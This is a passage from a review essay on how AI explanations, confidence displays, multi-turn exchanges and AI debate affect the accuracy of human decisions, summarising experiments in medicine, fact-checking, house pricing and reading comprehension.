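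The trial also cannot separate the effect of the AI's reasons from the effect of its advice, because no group saw only the AI's answer. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in the same journal, describes the control group as having no help from a language model. The film questions show that a wrong answer alone can lower accuracy and raise confidence, so some of the harm in the medical trial might have occurred without any explanation. The results do suggest that the wording mattered. On the most persuasive items, students with AI help chose the promoted wrong option 82 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent in the control group. On the less persuasive items, the figures were 42 and 23 percent.

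The students also knew very little of the material. Without help they scored 21 percent, about what guessing would give on five-option questions, so they had almost no knowledge to check an explanation against. Every explanation in the misleading group was false, whereas most AI systems in use are right more often than not.

### Do explanations cause overreliance?

A fair test of whether explanations persuade without informing gives people the same AI answers with and without explanations, and reports the results separately for cases where the AI is wrong. The clearest support comes from *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73 percent of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. When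 the AI gave explanations, students treated it as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. The researchers attribute this to explanations that were as persuasive for bad recommendations as for good ones.

Even here, the explanations helped on balance. The AI was right 73% of the time, so a gain of 6.3 points when it was right and a loss of 4.9 when it was wrong give a net gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). In another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, the gain is 4.3 points and the loss is 4.6. With the same share of right answers, the net gain would be about 1.9 points. The two versions agree on the direction of both effects but not on their size, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Where a doctor is there mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, the loss may matter more than the gain.

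Written reasons also led to overreliance in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of AI support. But the most useful explanation combined written reasons with heat maps. Explanations could also do harm when the AI was right, if the text beside its answer contained a lot of incorrect information, so bad reasons can cause underreliance too. In dermatology, lay users deferred to the AI most when a language model explained its answers, according to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

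Other results contradict the general claim. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance on the AI in large mazes, and explanations that matched parts of photographs helped people reject wrong bird names. In a small experiment with LSAT questions, students who saw written reasons corrected more of the AI's mistakes than students who saw only its answers. Cohen and colleagues found that explanations did not change students' accuracy on visual puzzles when the AI was wrong. In the cases where explanations reduced overreliance, people could compare them with something in front of them. That was harder for the students in the medical trials, who needed medical knowledge to judge the reasons, and for people predicting a stranger's income, because a sensible reason can accompany a wrong prediction.

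The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that people tend to accept more wrong answers when the explanations for them sound as good as those for right answers and people can't easily check them. Khanna and colleagues report that effect directly. Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues found only a tendency toward it, and neither team confirmed the increase in accepted wrong answers with a planned test.

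An explanation can also fail without persuading anyone, because its readers miss the warning in it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which explanations did not reliably help clinicians recognise a biased AI. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

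## Changing what the explanation shows and when it appears

In many of the experiments so far, people saw the AI's answer and its explanation together, and often accepted both without checking. A designer can change this within a single round of advice by making people think before the answer appears, showing evidence in place of an answer, pointing to information people have missed, or showing how uncertain the AI is.

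### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried them with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on their general opinion of it. Someone who already has an answer can compare it with the AI's.

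In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the right ingredient in the photograph. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

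In two of the designs, participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made participants click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
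|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, meals it got wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think raised the recovery rate from 8 to 27 percent and reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 percent, but joint accuracy rose by only 1 point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point improvement on those meals alone would have added almost 5 points. People must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient on about 67 percent of those meals, compared with 72 percent when the advice appeared at once. They rejected some good advice along with the bad, and this offset most of the gain because good advice was three times as common.

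All the groups were less accurate than the AI alone. People with forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI on the meals the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no reason from this experiment to prefer answering first to a simple delay.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but those two differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. This correlation could mean that effective designs are unpleasant to use, or that people who accept advice uncritically are happier with any system.

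The benefit also depended on need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much a person enjoys demanding thought. On meals the AI got wrong, people high in this trait got both the ingredient and the replacement right 2 percent of the time without forcing and 11 percent with it. People low in the trait went from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant difference. Both groups gained about equally on the easier half of the task, picking the ingredient, where the high group went from 8 to 29 percent and the low group from 9 to 26 percent.

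Answering before seeing the AI's answer can give people little protection against its mistakes. In a later experiment, reported in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. In the 203 cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the person switched to a wrong answer 94 times. Across all 2,160 decisions, accuracy rose only from 64.6 to 67.5 percent, although the AI was right 77.5 percent of the time. Nobody saw the AI's answer straight away, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

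Participants then saw the question again with one of six kinds of extra support. Two were meant to make them reflect, one by asking how confident they were and the other by asking them questions about the AI's suggestion. Neither significantly improved accuracy, but showing the AI's confidence did (p = 0.004). These comparisons are weak because only 18 people tried each kind of support and the paper is inconsistent about whether written and visual explanations helped.

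### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the recommendation itself is the problem, because people who see an answer tend to fixate on it and look for reasons to believe it. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Most AI systems that explain their answers resemble Bluster.

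When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That is weak evidence of which friend leads to better decisions, since in the meal experiment the people who liked a system most did worst when it was wrong. His better argument comes from research on experts, who typically use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely options and then look for evidence for and against each. An AI could help with that second step without recommending a decision. He calls this hypothesis-driven support, or evaluative AI.

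*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a tool that shows positive and negative evidence for several diagnoses on skin-cancer images. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma could use such a tool to see which features of the photograph support that diagnosis and which count against it, then check the same for an ordinary mole. An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the AI's diagnosis and against the others, so it doesn't help her develop her own idea if she disagrees.

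The tool uses a measure called weight of evidence. Suppose, in an invented example, that grey patterns appear in 60 percent of melanomas and 15 percent of other lesions. They are four times as common in melanomas, so seeing them supports that diagnosis. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of that ratio. It is positive when a feature supports the diagnosis, negative when the feature counts against it, and zero when the feature is equally common either way.

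Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*, using weight of evidence in experiments with people. Participants who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than those who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. Underreliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. Some increase is to be expected, because people who never see the AI's answer can't simply adopt it when it is right.

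The other drawback is that going through several options takes longer than accepting one. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore.

### Quotations without a verdict

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues also removed the verdict, and it shows which parts of an AI's output help. One group of raters worked alone, and nine other groups saw different parts of the AI assistant's output. The main results cover the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident and right only 60.5 percent of the time.

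| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and the AI's label | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus reasoning, label and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |

(The approximate figures are estimates. The first follows from the overall score and the AI's accuracy, and the others from the paper's statistical model. One caption gives the unaided score as 69.3 percent, but the scores on the AI's right and wrong sentences combine to about 67.)

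Raters who saw the AI's label, reasoning and confidence did better than unaided raters when the AI was right but much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Raters who saw only search results and quotations improved by 8 points when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. A page the AI has misread may still contain the fact needed to answer the question, and a rater who hasn't seen the AI's conclusion is freer to notice it.

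Leaving out the verdict isn't enough by itself. Raters who saw search results without the selected quotations scored 68.7 percent, about the same as unaided raters, so the assistant seems to have helped by finding the relevant sentences. Another group saw reasons to think the sentence was accurate alongside reasons to think it wasn't. This is close to what Miller recommends, but it produced the lowest score of all, 64.9 percent. These raters did not overrely on the AI, but they did not benefit when it was right either. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the text was twice as long as in the next-longest version, so many raters may have ignored it. The result counts against this format more than against two-sided evidence in general, and it doesn't cover debates over several turns.

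The advantage of quotations is also less certain than it looks in the table. They were the only form of help that significantly beat working alone (p = 0.023), but with nine forms compared, one such result would not be very surprising by chance. Raters with quotations also did not score significantly higher overall than those who saw the reasoning and the label as well. There is much stronger evidence that the label and reasoning mislead people when the AI is wrong (p < 0.001).

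Later, with a more practised pool of raters, unaided accuracy on these sentences had risen to 74.1 percent, and quotations no longer improved it. Showing raters the full output with its confidence score had earlier made little overall difference, but now it reduced accuracy to 70.0 percent.

Jain and colleagues also offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80 percent right. A larger bonus had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. In the Jain study, however, raters who saw the reasoning and label still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The results may differ because a plausible argument about an unfamiliar fact is harder to check than a path through a maze, even for someone who tries hard.

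All forms of assistance, including quotations, made raters slower. Raters may have spent some of the extra time opening the linked pages. This is desirable in fact-checking, but it costs money when there are thousands of sentences to check.

### Pointing to information the person lacks

Quotations tell raters things they didn't know, but feature scores usually don't, because they describe how the AI reached its prediction without regard to what the person already knows. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed a common type of feature score to account for that knowledge. The paper builds on the ideal decision-maker that some of the same researchers had used to measure reliance.

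SHAP, the common type of explanation, takes the difference between the AI's prediction for a case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. To find a feature's share, it measures how much the prediction changes when the AI receives that feature's value, and averages the change over every order in which the AI could receive the values.

Suppose an AI predicts the price of a house from its year of construction and the size of its garage. Its average prediction is $200,000. It predicts $140,000 given only the year, $170,000 given only the garage size, and $110,000 given both. Adding the year lowers the prediction by $60,000 whether it is added first or second, and adding the garage size lowers it by $30,000 in either order. The SHAP scores are therefore −$60,000 for the year and −$30,000 for the garage size, which together account for the $90,000 drop from the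 average.

These scores don't show whether the AI's prediction adds anything to the person's own guess. Guo and colleagues' version, ILIV-SHAP, measures how much a feature changes the quality of a decision rather than the prediction. The ideal decision-maker has the person's guess and knows from past cases how guesses and AI predictions relate to actual prices. A feature scores highly if adding it to the AI's prediction makes her estimate much more accurate.

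In the example, suppose the person guesses $170,000, and past sales show that the best estimate is halfway between the guess and the AI's prediction. Houses with this guess and the AI's full prediction of $110,000 then sell for $140,000 on average. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, what the ideal decision-maker would estimate from each of the AI's possible predictions and how far that estimate would be from $140,000.

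| What the AI knows | AI's prediction | Ideal estimate | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 200 | 185 | 45 | 2,025 |
| Year only | 140 | 155 | 15 | 225 |
| Garage only | 170 | 170 | 30 | 900 |
| Both | 110 | 140 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI receives the year first, the squared error falls by 1,800, from 2,025 to 225. If it receives the year second, the error falls by 900, from 900 to 0. The year's score is the average of the two, 1,350. For the garage, the error falls by 1,125 if it comes first and 225 if it comes second, so its score is 675. In their experiment, Guo and colleagues highlighted features that scored above 750 in these units, so here they would highlight the year but not the garage.

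Suppose instead that people's guesses already contained everything useful in the AI's prediction. The ideal decision-maker would keep the guess of $170,000 whatever the AI predicted, so her error would never change and both features would score zero. The ordinary SHAP scores would still be −$60,000 and −$30,000. The new scores therefore show where the AI's prediction adds useful information to people's guesses. But the calculation uses only those guesses, not the features people considered, so it can still highlight a feature that the person has already taken into account.

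In the experiment, 421 participants each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. They saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four facts that participants could understand. The two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent, but the first could add more to people's guesses because it also used the two disguised facts.

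| Explanation, with the AI that used all six facts | Reduction in average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 5.96 |
| SHAP scores | 5.88 |
| SHAP scores with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 |

Ordinary SHAP scores were no better than showing the prediction alone. Adding the highlights reduced people's error by about one more point. The highlights alone can't account for this, since people who saw them with the other AI improved by only 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 for everyone who used that AI. So the highlights may even have done harm when there was little extra information to point out.

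The gain is modest, and the setting was favourable because Guo and colleagues, as they acknowledge, built the complementary information into the task by hiding the meaning of two features. The figures measure improvement over people's own first guesses, so they show augmentation, not complementarity. The method also needs a record of unaided human decisions on similar cases with known outcomes. The researchers collected one for the experiment, but a hospital where doctors always see the AI's answer would have no such record. Because the record comes from other people, the highlights show what people tend to miss, which may differ from what the current user has missed.

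### Combining explanations with the AI's uncertainty

A confidence figure is much easier to produce than an explanation. If it is reliable, it helps a person decide when to follow the AI, while an explanation may help her understand the answer. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy when people could see the AI's confidence. In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2025) looked for other benefits of showing confidence and explanations together, and asked how the result depends on the person's own confidence.

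The study's 112 participants predicted whether people earned more than $100,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and occupation. They gave their own answer and their confidence in it, received the AI's help, and then gave a final answer. Before the main task, they practised on 12 cases and learned the correct answers. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was right 75 percent of the time, about as often as the participants.

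One group saw only the AI's prediction, and a second also saw its confidence in that prediction. A third group saw both, along with how often the AI correctly identified people in each income group. The fourth saw all of this plus two SHAP charts, one for the case at hand and one for the AI's predictions in general.

Every group except the one that saw only the AI's prediction ended up significantly more accurate than the AI. But only that group and the group that saw both the prediction and the AI's confidence improved significantly on their own first answers. The group that saw the confidence was therefore the only one to pass both tests for complementarity. The explanation group had less room to improve because its members were more accurate from the start. They also had to pass a short quiz on reading the charts before taking part, which may have selected more capable people. The experiment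 gives no sign that explanations improved accuracy, but these differences between the groups make the comparison less reliable.

Most of the gains came when the person was unsure and the AI was confident. When the person was confident and the AI wasn't, the AI's help made almost no difference. When both were confident, people who saw explanations became slightly less accurate, and they were the only group with a significant drop. Papantonis and Belle suggest that the explanations and high confidence together led to some overreliance.

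The explanations did help people understand the AI. In a test at the end, participants who had seen them were better at naming the features that most influenced the AI, predicting its answers, and judging which changes to a case would alter them. That understanding is useful to someone who has to audit the system or explain its decisions to others, but it did not visibly improve people's decisions about when to follow the AI. In the group that saw only the prediction and its confidence, people reported relying on the AI about 19 percent more when it was confident than when it wasn't. In the explanation group, reported reliance hardly changed with the AI's confidence.

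A confidence figure is useful only if it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. On the 280 difficult sentences in the fact-checking experiment, the AI's confidence ranged only from 50 to 62 percent, so it could do little to help raters decide which of those labels to believe. Raters who saw the label and the confidence without reasoning did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure when the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

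## Explanations exchanged over several turns

In the designs so far, the person receives the AI's help once and then decides. A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen and sees him flinch has information the AI lacks, but in a single round she can only accept or reject its answer. With a second turn, she can tell the AI what she found so it can recalculate, challenge one of its reasons, or ask about a diagnosis it left out.

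In a single round, the AI's accuracy is fixed before the person responds. Over several turns, the person's replies can raise it by supplying a missing fact, or lower it if the AI changes a correct answer because the person objected.

Free conversation doesn't reliably bring the benefit. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Participants credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who took more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suggest that people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People may have taken more turns on harder questions, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the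 extra turns reduced accuracy, but it weakens the case that cross-examination produced the gain.

### The Predict-and-Explain protocol

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more structured exchange, the Predict-and-Explain protocol (PXP). One side sends a prediction and an explanation. The other compares them with its own and replies with one of four tags, along with its current prediction and explanation.

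| How the message compares with the receiver's own view | Tag |
|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation both agree | RATIFY |
| Only one agrees, and the receiver changes its view | REVISE |
| Only one agrees, and the receiver keeps its view | REFUTE |
| Neither agrees | REJECT |

Baskar and colleagues apply the tags to a system that looked for Covid in chest X-rays. For one image, the system answered "not Covid", partly because it had found a low probability of air-space opacification, a cloudy area in the lung. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. Baskar and colleagues class objections that an explanation is incomplete as REFUTE. The exchange ended there because the system could not respond. A system able to respond might have re-examined that part of the lung, changed its answer to Covid and sent REVISE,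 and the radiologist could then have sent RATIFY. Over 30 images, the radiologist's responses counted as 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections.

An exchange is intelligible for one side if that side sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both sides. Sending only REFUTE isn't enough, since a person may refute a proof because she found a flaw in it or because she couldn't follow it.

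This definition doesn't measure accuracy. A doctor who drops a correct diagnosis because of a persuasive but false explanation sends REVISE, and the exchange can still count as intelligible. The paper connects revision with better performance only by assuming that a side improves when it revises its view to match the other's.

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) tested PXP with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*. They allowed up to ten messages per case and permitted REJECT only after a minimum number. The model diagnosed 20 X-rays and proposed ways to synthesise 20 drug molecules. For the X-rays, a database of expert diagnoses and reports stood in for the person, and another language model judged whether the explanations agreed. A chemist on the research team assessed the drug proposals,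 and the researchers also ran sessions with two chemists of different expertise.

In every test, at least 17 of the 20 sessions were two-way intelligible. In the main drug test, the chemist and the model agreed on 8 molecules within three exchanges and on 7 more after some refuting and revising.

The model's own performance also improved as the exchanges grew longer. That is unsurprising for the X-rays, because the database always supplied the expert diagnosis. Those diagnoses were fixed, so the X-ray test could not show whether people benefit. Mestha and colleagues did not measure whether the chemists' decisions improved, because they found it hard to set a baseline for specialists with different expertise. The tests therefore show that a language model can use corrections in a structured exchange, but they don't measure joint accuracy.

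### Two guarantees about what the AI leaves out

PXP labels the replies but does nothing to keep a right answer in the discussion. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, set limits on how often the AI may leave it out. In each round, the person lists the answers she considers possible, and the AI replies with its own list. Both can add text. She decides when to stop, and both sides then learn the right answer. In the version they tested, the method limits two kinds of error:

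- **Harm:** the right answer is on the person's list, but the AI's reply leaves it out.
- **Missed answer:** at the end, the right answer is on neither list.

Noorani and colleagues call the guarantee against missed answers "complementarity", although it concerns the AI's list and not joint accuracy. Users can also define the errors differently, for example by counting harm only if the person had listed the right answer in two consecutive rounds.

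To build its list, the AI estimates the probability of each answer. It includes an answer if one minus that probability is no higher than a threshold. Answers on the person's list have one threshold and all others have another. After each case, the method adjusts both thresholds:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − target)

The error term is 1 if that kind of error occurred and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The threshold can't fall below zero. If the target for harm is 5 percent and η is 0.1, a case with harm raises the threshold by 0.095, so the AI will keep more of the person's answers in future. A case without harm lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless cases therefore offset one harmful case, which holds the rate of harm near 1 in 20.

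Noorani and colleagues prove that over T cases, each error rate exceeds its target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). In the example, this bound is 11 percentage points after 100 cases and 1.1 after 1,000. The proof makes no assumptions about how the person behaves or how good the AI is. But the method must be given the right answer after every case, which is often impossible.

The guarantees also do little to ensure that the lists are useful. A poor AI can meet both targets by listing nearly every possible answer. Because each target is a share of all cases, a lenient target may require nothing of the AI. If the person's final list lacks the right answer in 40 percent of cases, the AI could miss it in all of those cases and still meet a 50 percent target for missed answers.

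Noorani and colleagues tested the method with 50 online participants, who each estimated the number of shapes in 20 cluttered images. They saw each image for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. The AI analysed a degraded copy and showed them a list of likely counts. They then saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, received a new list and gave a final range. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the AI.

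| Version | Target for harm | Target for missed answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

With version B, participants who initially missed the true count recovered it in 35.8 percent of trials when the AI's list included it and 6.4 percent when it didn't. With version A, participants who initially had the true count gave it up in 35.3 percent of trials with a harm error and 5.1 percent without one.

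Some of these differences may come from the images, because the AI probably included the true count more often on easy images, where people would also gain more from a second look. Comparing the versions is fairer because participants were randomly assigned to them. People gave up right answers more often with version B than with version A, which had the stricter target for harm. They recovered missed answers more often with version A than with version C, which had the looser target for missed answers. So what the AI leaves out seems to affect people's final answers. But each version had only about 17 participants, and nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show augmentation. Participants also saw ranges of numbers without reasons, so the experiment tests repeated advice more than explanations.

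### Agreement by repeated exchange

Noorani and colleagues don't require the person and the AI to agree, because the person is responsible for the decision. Earlier theorists studied what happens when two sides keep talking until they agree. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs must have equal estimates if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This holds even if they have seen different evidence. Later researchers showed that such people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their estimates.

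Real people are not perfectly rational, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of perfect rationality with a weaker one called conversation calibration. Suppose a doctor and an AI take turns estimating the probability that a patient has a disease, and stop when their estimates are close. The AI is conversation-calibrated if its estimates are right on average, given the doctor's last estimate. For example, among cases where the doctor has just said 60 percent and the AI replies with 70 percent, 70 percent of the patients must have the disease. The doctor's replies to the AI must meet the same condition.

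Each reply then improves accuracy, measured by squared error, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the disease, 0 if not). In the example, the doctor's 60 percent has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22, and the AI's 70 percent has one of 0.21. The improvement of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 gap between their figures, and the same rule holds for any gap.

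If the two sides' predictions differ by at least ε in a share δ of cases, the next reply reduces the average error by at least δε². The average error always lies between 0 and 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. Collina and colleagues prove that within that many rounds, the two sides agree to within ε in all but a share δ of cases. Where they agree, their final predictions have a lower squared error than either side's starting predictions.

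Agreeing to within 10 points in 90 percent of cases takes at most 1,000 rounds, and real exchanges could be much shorter. In another version, the two sides tell each other only which action they recommend, such as a treatment or a test. This takes at most 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 with the same settings, and the person's final decisions are better than her starting ones by whatever measure of value she chooses. If she values only being right, her accuracy rises, which is close to a proof of complementarity. One difference is that the AI speaks first, so her starting decision already responds to its advice and may differ from what she would have decided alone.

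Two sides can also agree without using all they know. Suppose a patient has a disease if and only if two test results differ, and each result is equally likely to be positive or negative. The doctor sees one result and the AI sees the other. Both put the probability of disease at 50 percent, so they agree immediately, even though sharing their results would have given them the answer.

A follow-up paper, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), gives conditions that rule out such cases. One is that the error reductions each side could achieve with its own information add up to at least the reduction they could achieve with both sides' information. The example fails this condition because neither side can reduce its error alone, but together they can eliminate it. When the condition holds, agreement can bring the two sides to the best accuracy achievable with a given type of predictor. When it fails,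 exchanging reasons may help where exchanging probabilities can't. In the example, if the doctor mentions her test result, the AI can work out the diagnosis.

These results have not yet been shown to hold for people. Collina and colleagues show how to make any AI model conversation-calibrated with any partner, but they have to assume that the person is calibrated too. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption, because AI advice made people more confident and less accurate. If only the AI is calibrated, its replies still improve on the person's estimates, but she can lose that gain in her next reply, and she makes the final decision.

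### Debate with human judges

In a debate, two AI systems, or two people standing in for them, argue for different answers, and a human judge decides between them. Supporters expect true answers to have an advantage because each debater can expose the other's false claims. To do this, the debaters need a second turn in which they can respond to each other.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can usually ask questions. Consultancy is a harsher test than ordinary AI advice because the assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always followed the adviser would be right only 50 percent of the time.

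In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people from New York University, most of them experienced debaters, to act as debaters, advisers and judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters and advisers could read the story. They could show the judge short, verified quotations, and the judge chose when to end the exchange.

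Judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with a single adviser (p = 0.04). Without help they could only guess. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for exchanges with a single adviser. In 52 percent of the wrong decisions with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. But in 25 percent of the wrong decisions in debates, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other.

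Debate had no advantage over a single adviser when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with a single adviser, probably because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When GPT-4 was the single adviser, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent if it argued for the right one. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40 percent of the time.

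AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the judge again could not see the source text. Human judges were wrong in 12 percent of debates and in 22 percent of sessions with a single adviser.

Earlier experiments had found no benefit from short debates. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges working under time limits did no better when they saw an argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counterarguments, which didn't help either. Judges were most accurate when they saw no arguments and faced no strong pressure to abstain when unsure. The successful experiments differed in several ways, including longer exchanges and judges who relied entirely on the debaters for evidence.

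Newer studies test whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The participants had no expertise in these fields, and each judged one session. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text to draw on.

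| Experiment | Single adviser: before → after | Debate: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters | about 50% → 74% | about 50% → 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% → 80% | about 50% → 78% |
| Covid-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Scientific and technological developments | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The Covid-19 result is the stronger of the two newer ones. After the sessions, people who had seen debates were about 10 points more accurate than those who had heard a single adviser (p < 0.01), and the two groups had started with almost the same accuracy. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started 10 points below the other group and finished 9 points above it. Its improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it had more room to improve because it started below 50 percent on two-option questions, and its final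 score was only modestly better than guessing.

These comparisons between debate and a single adviser also don't show how much the debaters' replies to each other contribute, because the judge in a debate gets a second argument as well as the rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a way to measure this, called double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments for both answers but neither side sees the other's. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy comes from rebuttal.

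Reading arguments for both sides can help even when the AI has already chosen an answer. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Everyone could talk to the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

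Debate has its clearest successes when compared with an adviser who is wrong half the time, but a capable AI is usually right far more often than that. On the questions used by Carro and colleagues, the language model GPT-5.2 was right 84.8 percent of the time before reading any debate. Human judges were most accurate when groups of them combined their answers by weighted voting after a debate, reaching 65.3 percent.

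## How the person's starting competence changes the result

Starting competence is how accurate a person is without the AI. A less competent person has more to gain from following an AI, because more of her own answers are wrong, but she is also less able to notice when the AI is wrong. Most judges in the debate experiments knew little about the questions, so they had little to check the debaters' claims against, whereas a specialist could test the same arguments against what she already knows.

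### Both effects on one task

In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 58 people of differing skill who already played Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in videos of vessels in mouse brains. Participants judged 40 videos alone, then practised on 40 with an AI's recommendation, learning the right answer each time. They then judged another 40 with the AI but no feedback. The AI was simulated and was right on exactly 75 percent of the videos. It gave no explanations, so the results show how competence changes the effect of advice alone.

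The researchers sorted participants into three groups by their unaided accuracy.

| Group | Alone | With AI, all videos | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers (16 people) | 51% | 67% | 77% | 36% |
| Middle performers (33) | 68% | 74% | 77% | 60% |
| High performers (9) | 88% | 88% | 91% | 80% |

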